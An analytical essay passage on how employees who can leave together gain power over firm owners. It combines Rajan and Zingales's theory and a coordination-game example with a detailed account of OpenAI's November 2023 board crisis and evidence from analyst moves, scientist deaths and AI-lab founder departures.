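It is also hard to tell whether the owners made a mistake, because nobody can observe how the company would have done if Saatchi had stayed. Herro told The Independent that Saatchi was a "brilliant ad-man with no business sense" whose spending would eventually have ruined the company. Saatchi's resignation letter, which The Media Leader printed, complained that the loss of business had been judged "a price worth paying". If he was right, the shareholders or directors had anticipated at least some of the damage and accepted it.

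### Why easier finance weakened owners

Leaving with a team is only useful if the team can pay for what it needs. Rajan and Zingales argue that firms used to stay together because managers needed the firm's money. Managers with a new idea relied on their employer's profits to develop it, and the owners were willing to pay because the firm would own the result. In the last decades of the twentieth century, capital became easier to raise, so managers could leave, find their own investors and buy the same equipment.

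Shareholders unintentionally contributed to this change. In the 1980s, they began to demand that managers justify new investments instead of spending the firm's cash as they liked. Rajan and Zingales point out that a manager who can convince skeptical shareholders to back a project can probably convince an outside investor too. Shareholders gained control over their firms' cash, but may have lost some of the best investment opportunities. Cheaper finance might not increase total investment, because firms have less reason to invest if employees can take the resulting opportunities elsewhere.

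As evidence, Rajan and Zingales cite Amar Bhidé's finding that people who used an idea from a previous job founded 71 percent of the companies in the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing young American firms. This is good evidence that employees can take ideas with them, but it does little to show that easier finance made this possible, because Rajan later noted that founders of Inc. 500 companies typically relied on savings, family, friends and credit cards. The figure also covers only companies that succeeded, so it cannot show how often employees leave with an idea or how much their old employers lose.

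Zingales adds that the growth of world trade over the same period created more independent suppliers, and so more places where employees could use their skills. Some changes, however, helped owners. Rajan and Zingales acknowledge that intellectual property may have become better protected. They also suggest that consulting firms grew because their staff rely on a shared database of past work, which consultants can't use after they leave.

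### What boards can do before a crisis

Rajan and Zingales argue that Saatchi's directors should have acted much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who met which clients. Most boards appoint the top managers, set their pay and leave them to organize the firm. Saatchi's board left these decisions to the chairman, which let him build the power it later had to confront. If British Airways had known several senior people well, and those people had depended on colleagues throughout the agency, the airline would have had less reason to follow him.

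A firm can also make its products depend on each other. If every product carries the same brand, a group that leaves with one of them must sell it without the name customers recognize. The firm can also keep a large core of employees whose skills are worth much less elsewhere. They are unlikely to leave, and they allow the firm to operate on a scale that a departing group cannot match. Innovating quickly also helps, because the technology a departing group takes with it may be obsolete by the time it has hired enough people to use it.

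This advice is more practical for a founder or a full-time chief executive than for a board that meets a few times a year. Directors who assign client meetings may annoy the executives they hope to keep, and may know too little about the work to assign the meetings well. Rajan and Zingales concede that such intrusion may do owners more harm than good. If so, they write, owners will have to give employees more of the gains, for example through stock that employees receive only if they stay.

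### Making the founder replaceable

A firm that depends on its founder's talent is hard to finance, because investors know she could demand most of the profits once they have paid in their money. In his 2012 address to the American Finance Association, Rajan argues that an innovative firm must go through two transformations. The founder first makes it different from its competitors, with staff who specialize in her way of doing things. To attract outside money, she must then make the people in it replaceable, including herself, which Rajan calls standardization.

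A founder who has handled product development, marketing, personnel and finance herself might split them into four departments that professional managers could run. She might also introduce formal budgets, replace informal promises to staff with written policies, and patent inventions that the firm had kept secret. The product can remain unusual while the jobs become more like jobs at other firms.

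Suppose the company makes 100 under its founder and would make 20 under a replacement. In Rajan's model, the investors can threaten to replace the founder, so they get the 20 they could have without her plus half of the other 80. That gives them 60 and her 40. If standardization would let a replacement make 80, the investors get 90 and she gets 10.

She may accept this because she also owns shares. She will eventually retire and sell them, and buyers will pay more if future chief executives cannot demand a large part of the profits. The more shares she keeps, the further she is willing to standardize. But she always standardizes less than her investors would like, because she loses bargaining power by doing so. This helps explain how founders can sell firms that once depended on them, and why Rajan considers a lively stock market so important to innovation.

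Rajan finds some support in a study by Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg, who followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans to the stock market. At first, 46 percent said the expertise of their managers or employees set them apart. By the time they went public or soon after, only 16 percent said so, and fewer were still run by their founders. However, the percentages come from the companies' own descriptions, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to play down its dependence on a few people. The sample also leaves out companies that never went public, some perhaps because nobody could replace the founder.

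Standardization has drawbacks. Employees often work hard in the hope of reaching the top, and they have less reason to do so if investors take nearly everything the top job used to pay. Rules and procedures also make it harder to try something new. Rajan's example is Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, which played a key role in inventing laser printing and the graphical user interface. Xerox's management was skeptical of the researchers, and other companies commercialized many of the center's inventions.

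Rajan also thinks standardization has become harder. Patents and brands have replaced machinery as the critical assets of many firms, and they lose their value unless creative people keep renewing them. Even if investors could replace any one manager, he writes, the whole management team might still leave together and take the firm's value with it. A new manager usually relies on the colleagues who remain, and there may be none after a joint departure.

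## How separate decisions to quit become a joint threat: OpenAI in November 2023

A management team that leaves together can take a firm's value with it, but its members have to resign one at a time, and each has to guess what the others will do. A member who resigns alone may give up a good job and change nothing, but if everyone else leaves, there may not be much of a company left to stay at.

Suppose a researcher objects to something her board has done. If most of her colleagues stay, staying is worth 100 to her, because the company is still a good place to work. If most of them leave, staying is worth only 10. Leaving is worth 60 if another company has guaranteed her a job, and 20 if she would have to look for one.

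| Her choice | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 10 |
| Leave with a guaranteed job | 60 | 60 |
| Leave without one | 20 | 20 |

Let *q* be her estimate of the probability that most of her colleagues will leave. Staying is then worth 100(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 100 − 90*q*. With the guarantee, leaving is worth 60, so she leaves if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. Without the guarantee, leaving is worth 20, so she leaves only if *q* is above 8/9, or about 89 percent.

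A company's staff could therefore be furious with their board and still all stay, because each expects the others to stay. Economists call this a coordination game, in which nobody gains by being the only one to leave or the only one to stay. The guarantee makes it much easier to start an exodus. A researcher who thinks her colleagues are equally likely to stay or leave would stay without the guarantee but leave with it.

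When an offer goes to the entire staff rather than privately to one star, the researcher also knows that her colleagues have heard it and now need less persuading to leave. The offer therefore lowers her own threshold and raises her estimate of *q*.

A public letter affects only *q*. If 500 people sign a letter that everyone can read, each of them learns how many others are angry and knows that the others have learned it too. A secret poll with the same result would inform only whoever ran it and leave the staff as uncertain as before.

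In the example, everyone gets 100 if they all stay and 60 if they all leave, so the staff would rather stay. They threaten to leave in the hope that the board will reverse its decision before they go.

### Why a signature costs less than a resignation

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sent their board a letter saying they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The letter did not commit anyone to leaving. An employee who signed kept her salary, her shares and the right to change her mind, and she could see how many others signed before she had to decide whether to resign.

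Signing still carries a risk, because the board might win and remember who signed. The first few signers take the most risk, since a board could easily dismiss five people but can hardly dismiss 500, so it helps if senior people sign first. Once nearly everyone has signed and the dismissed boss looks likely to return, an employee may worry more about being one of the few who haven't signed.

Suppose a researcher values a reversal of the board's decision at 20 and puts the downside of signing at 1. If the reversal were her only reason to sign, she would do so only if her name raised the chance of it by more than five percentage points, and one name among hundreds rarely does. When almost everyone signs a letter, the signers must have other motives as well, such as anger, loyalty or caution.

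### From the dismissal to Sunday night

Much of the evidence about what happened at OpenAI comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued over its shift from a nonprofit to a business. Several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath in 2026, and the jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The claims concerned the nonprofit's purpose and money, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

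The board had six members in November 2023, so four made a majority. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat, and that venture capital firms such as Sequoia had no say either.

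Sutskever testified in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that doing so was not feasible until several directors had left the board. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. At the trial, he confirmed that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors were also worried about Altman's resistance to their oversight. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest.

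Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four directors signed a document on November 16 that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of it one minute before the public. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

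Microsoft had an alternative ready by the next day. Its president and top lawyer, Brad Smith, had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday morning, according to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Nadella forwarded Smith's message to Altman. The message said Microsoft would support Altman in whatever way he needed, including by taking on OpenAI's team at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. Altman therefore knew about this outside option almost two days before most of his former staff did.

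Over the weekend, hundreds of employees supported Altman online, many posting that "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Murati, now in charge, tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. Altman negotiated with the directors at OpenAI's offices on Sunday. D'Angelo looked for an arrangement the board could accept, but Altman and Nadella told him that his proposal did not work.

That night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. In a statement, they stood by their decision as "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees, she answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

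### The letter and the settlement

On Monday, November 20, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Fortune (2023) described this as the best of both worlds for Microsoft, which would keep its stake in the company and employ two of OpenAI's founders. Nadella then told Bloomberg that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft. In their letter, the staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for all of them.

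Murati signed the letter first. By the time Fox Business obtained a copy on Monday, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed, or roughly two thirds. Confino reported that more than 700 had signed by that evening, and Field gives a final count of more than 750. News outlets gave different totals for OpenAI's staff, but by any of them more than nine in ten employees had signed by Monday night.

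The letter demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. It complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and about their decision to replace Murati within two days.

Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal and written the memo behind it. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman and Brockman were off the board, and three of the four remaining directors still opposed them, so Sutskever's change of side did not give Altman's supporters a majority. Even so, early on Monday Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors were close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

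The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reported that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and that Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. The staff had reversed Altman's dismissal, but their letter had demanded the removal of every director, and D'Angelo stayed.

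### What Microsoft added to the threat

The claim being tested applies to people who could recreate most of a firm's value elsewhere and are ready to leave together. OpenAI's staff had shown some readiness before anyone knew the outcome, since by Monday night more than 700 of them had signed the letter and they had a standing job offer. But they could not have rebuilt OpenAI by themselves, because they would have needed an enormous amount of computing power and the right to use the technology they had developed.

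Microsoft could supply both computing power and access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that Altman had once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that he had insisted on access to the intellectual property because Microsoft was handing over much of its core development to OpenAI, the news site GeekWire reported. Discussing what would have happened if OpenAI had imploded, he said at the trial, "It all just doesn't disappear," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

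Microsoft therefore had the machines and a right to the technology, but lacked most of the people who knew how to improve it. With Microsoft's resources, those people could have left OpenAI and continued their work far more easily than on their own. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had in effect given OpenAI's intellectual property to Microsoft "on a platter".

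OpenAI would be evidence against the claim if investors, rather than staff, caused the reversal. Microsoft did try to influence the outcome. Nadella acknowledged discussing with colleagues 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned, and the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the venture capitalist Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He described his views as suggestions that OpenAI's board could have ignored. The board later appointed one person he had suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation.

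The order of events is some evidence against giving Microsoft all the credit. Nadella pressed for Altman's return throughout the weekend, but the directors still appointed Shear on Sunday night. They gave way only after the open job offer, the letter and Sutskever's change of side, which all came within about a day. The weekend is also evidence against giving the staff all the credit, because their public campaign for Altman hadn't moved the board either. The timing doesn't show which of Monday's events mattered most, and the offer and the letter reinforced each other.

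Microsoft could also have pressured the board by threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing power, but that would have been much more expensive. According to a memo that Musk's lawyer raised at the trial, Smith had projected in January 2023 that Microsoft's $13 billion investment would return $92 billion. A paralyzed OpenAI would have returned very little. By offering jobs, Microsoft put pressure on the board while protecting itself in case the board refused.

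Nadella's testimony suggests that he took the staff seriously. He said he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He would have had less reason to worry about departures if Microsoft, as an investor, could have settled the matter alone.

### Altman as the critical resource

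The staff may have been powerful only because Altman was OpenAI's critical resource, in Rajan and Zingales's sense. He had recruited many of its employees, raised its money and handled its relationship with Microsoft. In their letter, the staff threatened to leave for a Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would run, not for just any competitor.

Altman also helped to coordinate the threat. He discussed with Murati when to send the letter, and he had known since Saturday that Microsoft was prepared to hire the whole team. In the example above, the researchers have to guess what their colleagues will do. A popular leader with a definite destination makes guessing easier, because each researcher expects the others to go there too. A dismissed executive whom nobody wanted to follow could not have helped them coordinate in this way, even if the researchers had been just as talented.

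But Altman alone could not have forced the board to take him back. The directors had already shown they were willing to lose him and had let Brockman go as well. Maurice Saatchi's company survived when he left with a handful of colleagues, and OpenAI might have survived a similar loss. Murati was evidently worried about losing researchers too. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement to bring the team together, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

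The events of November 2023 support the narrower claim that staff can reverse a decision when they agree on a leader to follow, but give little reason to think that staff could as easily block, say, the release of a model. A better test would be a case in which the same researchers opposed a decision that had nothing to do with their leader.

### The pending share sale

OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want the dismissal reversed. They held profit participation units, a claim on the company's profits, and investors were about to buy some of these units from them at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed the dismissal had ended the sale, wrote that each key employee's units would have been worth $10 million or more. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that outside investors were pulling out and considering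 marking their stakes down to zero. The sale, to a group led by Thrive Capital, eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The chapter calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI had carefully protected its board from shareholders but not from superstakeholders, who wanted profits just as much and could also cripple the company by leaving. An ordinary shareholder can only sell, but a researcher with shares can also take her skills elsewhere, and Microsoft could withdraw its servers.

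This explains the board's weakness persuasively, but it is less convincing on why people signed, and the chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. The employees had money at stake, but so would the staff of almost any successful start-up whose chief executive suddenly lost his job. Many of them may also have thought that Altman ran the company well, or that the board had treated him badly. Any of these motives could have led them to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures which ones mattered.

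Sutskever owned a large stake, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified in his deposition that he had not worried about losing it that weekend. He had reason to say so, but he had voted for the dismissal while the share sale was still pending, so concern about money did not stop him then.

In any case, employees who are about to lose $10 million each have a strong reason to object, but that alone does not give them power. Without somewhere else to go, OpenAI's staff would have had to object from inside a company they could not afford to leave. The pending sale may even have weakened their threat to quit, because their units in OpenAI might have become worthless if they had left for Microsoft. Anyone who hoped to be paid for those units needed the board to give way.

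Microsoft's estimate shows how much it might have cost to replace that money. Nadella testified that compensating Altman, his leadership team and others could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. This was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Spread over 770 people, it comes to about $32 million each, although senior people would presumably have received far more. The staff did not have this figure when they signed their letter, which cited an assurance of jobs.

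### How much peer pressure there was

More than nine tenths of the staff signed the letter, some of them almost certainly with reluctance. The interim chief executive had signed first, colleagues could see who else had signed, and by Monday evening few employees had yet to sign. An employee who privately agreed with the directors would have gained almost nothing by refusing, and might soon have had to explain her refusal to Altman.

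Peer pressure probably explains some of the last 200 signatures, but not so easily the first few hundred, which came before there was a large majority to join and while the board still held firm.

Reluctant signatures can also make a threat more effective. If an employee sees 700 names, she will think it more likely that most of her colleagues will leave, whatever their reasons for signing. Leaving may then be her best choice too, even if she would rather have stayed. But if everyone suspects that everyone else signed to avoid trouble, the list is weak evidence of who would leave, and the board might reasonably refuse to give in.

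Murati's name was at the top of the letter demanding Altman's return, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. In testimony recorded for the trial, she again said that he had told people contradictory things and created chaos, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever also signed, despite having written the memo. At least two of the most important signers therefore had serious complaints about Altman. A signature could mean that someone admired him, or that they thought OpenAI would collapse without him.

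### The board's silence about its reasons

The directors told the public almost nothing about why they had dismissed Altman, and they told their biggest investor, Microsoft, little more. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" on what the lack of candor was, and that he thought some jealousy might have been involved. He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever, who still defended his reasons for the dismissal, testified that the process had been rushed and that the board lacked experience and had accepted poor legal advice.

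The directors' silence weakened their position because each employee was trying to predict what the others would do. Employees who had heard no convincing reason for the dismissal could safely assume that their colleagues hadn't either. A detailed explanation on Friday might have persuaded some of them that Altman had to be removed, and might have led the rest to doubt that a mass departure was coming. By Monday, the directors would have had to change the minds of people who had already signed the letter threatening to quit.

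Toner places much of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati declined to tell her own team how much Murati's complaints had contributed to the decision, and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realizing "that she was the wind". On this account, the directors were relying on Murati, whom the staff trusted, to make their decision seem legitimate. She would not do so, and their formal power to appoint her did not let them compel her support.

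Toner has an interest in this version, since it moves responsibility away from the board. The directors could have explained themselves instead of leaving it to Murati. They also apparently acted without first securing her support, which was a serious oversight if their plan depended on it.

Still, a fuller explanation might not have saved the decision. Murati told Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and she signed anyway. Sutskever, who knew the reasons better than anyone, signed too. By Monday, both were concerned with whether the company would survive, and a good case against Altman would not have settled that. An explanation would probably have helped most on the first day, before anyone expected an exodus.

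### Whether the staff would really have left

Nobody can know how many of the signers would have gone to Microsoft, because the board gave way before they had to choose. But they did have offers, and the people making them expected some of the staff to accept. SemiAnalysis wrote on the day of Nadella's announcement that a mass exodus was under way and that hundreds of technical staff would move. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined him.

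There are also good reasons to doubt that all 700 would have left, since they had said only that they might. Most of them had chosen a start-up over a company like Microsoft, and they would have had to give up valuable units for terms they had not yet seen. Some would have gone to other labs, as Murati feared, and a group scattered among several employers is worth less to each employer than one that moves together.

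The threat did not require every signer to leave. If OpenAI had 770 employees and 700 had signed, about 55 percent of the signers would have had to leave for OpenAI to lose a majority of its staff. In the illustrative example, an employee with a guaranteed job leaves if she puts the chance of that above 44 percent. Without Microsoft's guarantee, she would have to be 89 percent sure, and a letter saying only that people "may" resign would probably not have convinced her.

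Who leaves also matters more than how many leave. A lab could replace many of its administrative staff within months, but might never recover from losing the few dozen researchers who knew how to train its best models. OpenAI's directors could not tell from the number of signatures how many of those researchers were ready to go. They had to judge this within a day or two, without help from the executives who knew the researchers best, since most of those executives wanted Altman back.

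### Whether the board could have let them go

The directors could legally have accepted the resignations and carried on with Shear. In a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed, but OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity above its duty to investors, so a director who thought the company had become dangerous might sincerely prefer that it cease to exist.

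Microsoft's offer undermined this position. If most of the staff had followed Altman there, the work would have continued with much the same people, machines and technology, but without a nonprofit board above it. According to Murati, the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was trying to build. If they had held firm, they would have lost their company, and Altman might still have had a hand in building AGI at Microsoft.

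Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were more receptive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. A merger would have given OpenAI experienced leaders from a competing lab, including some former OpenAI employees, but the staff could still have left for Microsoft.

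So the directors could still choose, but only between bad outcomes. When they settled, they reversed the dismissal and three of them lost their seats. In return, OpenAI kept its staff and its nonprofit board, D'Angelo stayed on that board, and the new directors hired an outside law firm to investigate the dismissal.

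## How much of a firm's value leaves with its people

OpenAI's directors had a day or two to guess how much of their company would survive if the staff who had signed the letter left. Management scholars and economists have studied similar questions in investment banks, medical schools and start-ups, where they can measure what happened after many departures.

The value that departing staff can recreate elsewhere can differ from the damage they do to the firm by leaving. In the earlier example of an owner and two researchers, portability determined both sides' losses because the owner made nothing once both researchers had left, but real firms can hire replacements. Suppose a firm worth 100 loses a team that builds a new business worth 60. If the firm keeps its customers and soon finds new staff, it might still be worth 90. Now suppose a second firm, also worth 100, loses a team whose members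 scatter to jobs where they produce only 10 in total. If nobody who remains understands the product, that firm might be worth only 30. The second team's departure would do more harm, even though its threat to leave is harder to believe.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts at investment banks study companies and advise professional investors on which shares to buy. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 US banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts whom the magazine Institutional Investor ranked among the best in an industry in any of those years. The magazine asks money managers to score analysts on six criteria, including earnings estimates and choice of stocks, and gives larger investors' scores more weight.

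Of the analysts who changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. Analysts should have been unusually able to maintain their performance at a new employer, because most lived around New York and rarely had to relocate, and they went on covering the same industry for the same clients. On Wall Street, 85 percent of the people interviewed for the study thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

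The size of the fall depended on where they went. Groysberg and his coauthors compared the six biggest investment banks with the other 72, which gave their staff far fewer resources.

| Type of move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
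| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour.

These results suggest that stars don't take all their value with them when they move, though an average fall of 20 percent still leaves them with about four fifths of their measured performance. That doesn't mean they could take four fifths of a bank's value, because a bank also earns money from traders, salespeople and its own capital.

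The results for teams better support the claim that people gain power by leaving together. *Can They Take It With Them?*, an academic article on star analysts who switched employers, reports that performance declined most among those who went to weaker firms and those who went alone. Analysts who took colleagues with them showed no significant decline, either immediately or later. Much of what a star loses by moving alone may therefore be the help of particular colleagues. However, the analysts were not randomly assigned to move alone or in teams. A star whom colleagues are willing to follow may have better prospects anyway, and an employer that hires a whole team has probably planned more carefully for its arrival.

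A team that moves together can also fail at its new firm. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, Arthur Kirsch, the head of its equity business, took 70 hand-picked professionals to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank that wanted to expand. Within two years most of the stars had left because they could not rebuild their business there without a strong bank to support them. Kirsch resigned in December 1992.

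Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, found that star analysts did worse in both the short and long term when their new firm hired them to start an activity it did not already have. A group that leaves to found a company is in a similar position, since it has no established operation to join.

### What a scientist's death costs colleagues

Sudden deaths show the effect of losing a colleague more clearly than job changes do, because people who change jobs have usually chosen a good moment to leave and their old colleagues can still telephone them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines the unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were 67 or younger and still active in research. It follows their coauthors at American medical schools, 5,267 pairs of scientist and coauthor in all, and compares each coauthor with a similar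 researcher whose eminent collaborator was still alive.

After the scientist's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, with each paper weighted by its journal's standing. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years, and Azoulay and his colleagues found no sign of recovery. It was steepest, at 12.2 percent, among coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the scientist's. Working at the same institution made no clear difference, and neither did the scientist's connections to the committees that award federal grants. Losing the scientist's ideas seems to have hurt the coauthors more than losing favors, which fits Rajan and Zingales's view that one person's talent can be a critical resource.

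An eight percent loss is small for any one colleague, but each scientist had 47 of these coauthors on average. Together they lost roughly as much work as if four of them had stopped publishing, in addition to what the scientist would have written. Still, more than nine tenths of the coauthors' work continued.

The coauthors were faculty members with their own careers and grants, so they probably depended on the dead scientist less than employees in one company depend on each other. They also lost one collaborator at a time. If 20 people who complement each other leave a lab in the same week, the damage could be much more than 20 times that of one departure, because nobody is left to cover for them.

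### Companies that replaced their managers

Venture capitalists argue about whether to bet on the management team (the "jockey") or the business (the "horse"). Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) studied this question in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, using the 50 venture-backed companies that Rajan cites in his argument about replaceable founders. They recorded what each company sold and who ran it at three points: an early business plan, the initial public offering, and about three years after the offering.

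Only one of the 50 companies changed its core business, but managers changed far more often. At the last date, 32 companies still had data. The chief executive from the business plan was still in charge at 44 percent of them, and only about a quarter of the other top executives remained. Founders were less likely to stay in charge if the company had patents or significant physical assets from the start. In the simplest estimate, the difference was 44 percentage points by the last date, although with only 32 companies the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger. Hart and Moore's theory would predict this pattern, since people matter less to a company when other assets hold it together.

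Kaplan and his coauthors also estimate that founders kept between 10.8 and 19.6 percent of the value of their companies as a reward for their original contribution. Chief executives owned an average of 9.8 percent of the shares just before the public offering, compared with 19.1 percent in an earlier sample of companies that went public between 1978 and 1987. The lower figure fits poorly with Zingales's argument that firms had come to depend more on human capital, because the people who supplied it should then have been getting a larger share.

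The study is evidence against the claim that owners depend on particular people, but it provides little evidence about joint departures. These managers left over about six years, often after investors had found their replacements, and a board that replaces its executives this way always has some in place. Few of the founders who left started another company.

Chicago Booth Review's *Should the ‘Jockey’ Come Before the ‘Horse’?* (2025) describes research by Young Soo Jang and Steven Kaplan on the internal decisions of one American venture capital firm between 2015 and 2021. The research suggests that venture capitalists tend to put too much weight on founding teams. Investors in a new AI lab often have little besides the founding team to judge.

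### Anthropic's founders

In late 2020, OpenAI's vice president of research, Dario Amodei, left the company after disagreements about its direction. His sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The group included Tom Brown, lead author on the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led research on how language models improve with more data and computing power. They had to leave GPT-3's model weights and OpenAI's code behind, but they knew how to build such a model and had good reason to expect that a larger one would work better.

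Anthropic's founders also needed money. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By early February 2023, Google had invested about $300 million more and agreed to supply computing power. Anthropic had raised about $1 billion when it released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023, about two years after its founding. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion.

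Anthropic is the best evidence that a group can leave a frontier lab and build another one, though this may be harder now. By outside estimates, the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost around $5 million, so Anthropic's first $124 million could have paid for many runs of that size. The same sum would cover about three days of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic now pays SpaceX. This comparison exaggerates the change a little, because Anthropic now also needs computing power to serve its customers, but a group leaving today would still have to persuade investors to risk far more.

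The founding of Anthropic is much weaker evidence that people who can leave can override the people in charge. OpenAI did not change direction to keep Anthropic's founders. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, raised billions more from Microsoft, and was soon worth far more than when they left. Unlike a machine, knowledge can be used in two places at once, so a researcher who takes hers to a new company does not take it away from her former colleagues. The founders could rebuild a great deal, but OpenAI still had enough people who knew how to train large models to manage without them.

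The claim being tested is about people on whom most of a firm's value depends, and most of OpenAI's value turned out not to depend on Anthropic's founders. OpenAI's leaders could not have been sure of this in 2020. If most of the research staff had left with the Amodeis, as most of the staff later threatened to leave with Altman, the two companies' histories might have been very different.

### Thinking Machines Lab loses its founders

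Mira Murati, the first person to sign the 2023 letter, left OpenAI the following year. In February 2025 she founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues, including Lilian Weng, who had built one of OpenAI's safety teams. That July the company raised about $2 billion, then a record for a start-up's first major funding round, according to iFanr's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职* (2026). The investors valued it at $12 billion, although it had not yet released a product. They were paying mostly for the people, who could leave the company in which the investors now held shares.

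At least four of Thinking Machines' founders left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, and OpenAI said the same day that it was rehiring him and another founder, Luke Metz. Weng resigned in July 2026, writing that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She had considered a smaller role but did not think it would suit her. Within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

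Meta could not keep Tulloch for long either. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that he was leaving and had waited until the company launched its new family of models and its AI assistant, Muse.

The founders who left Thinking Machines did so at different times and for different reasons, so their departures were not a joint threat. Murati's decision about Zoph stood, even though others followed him to OpenAI. The company released its first large model, Inkling, a few days before Weng resigned, when at least three founders had already left. The remaining staff were evidently able to finish the model, although nobody can tell how much better or earlier it would have been if those founders had stayed.

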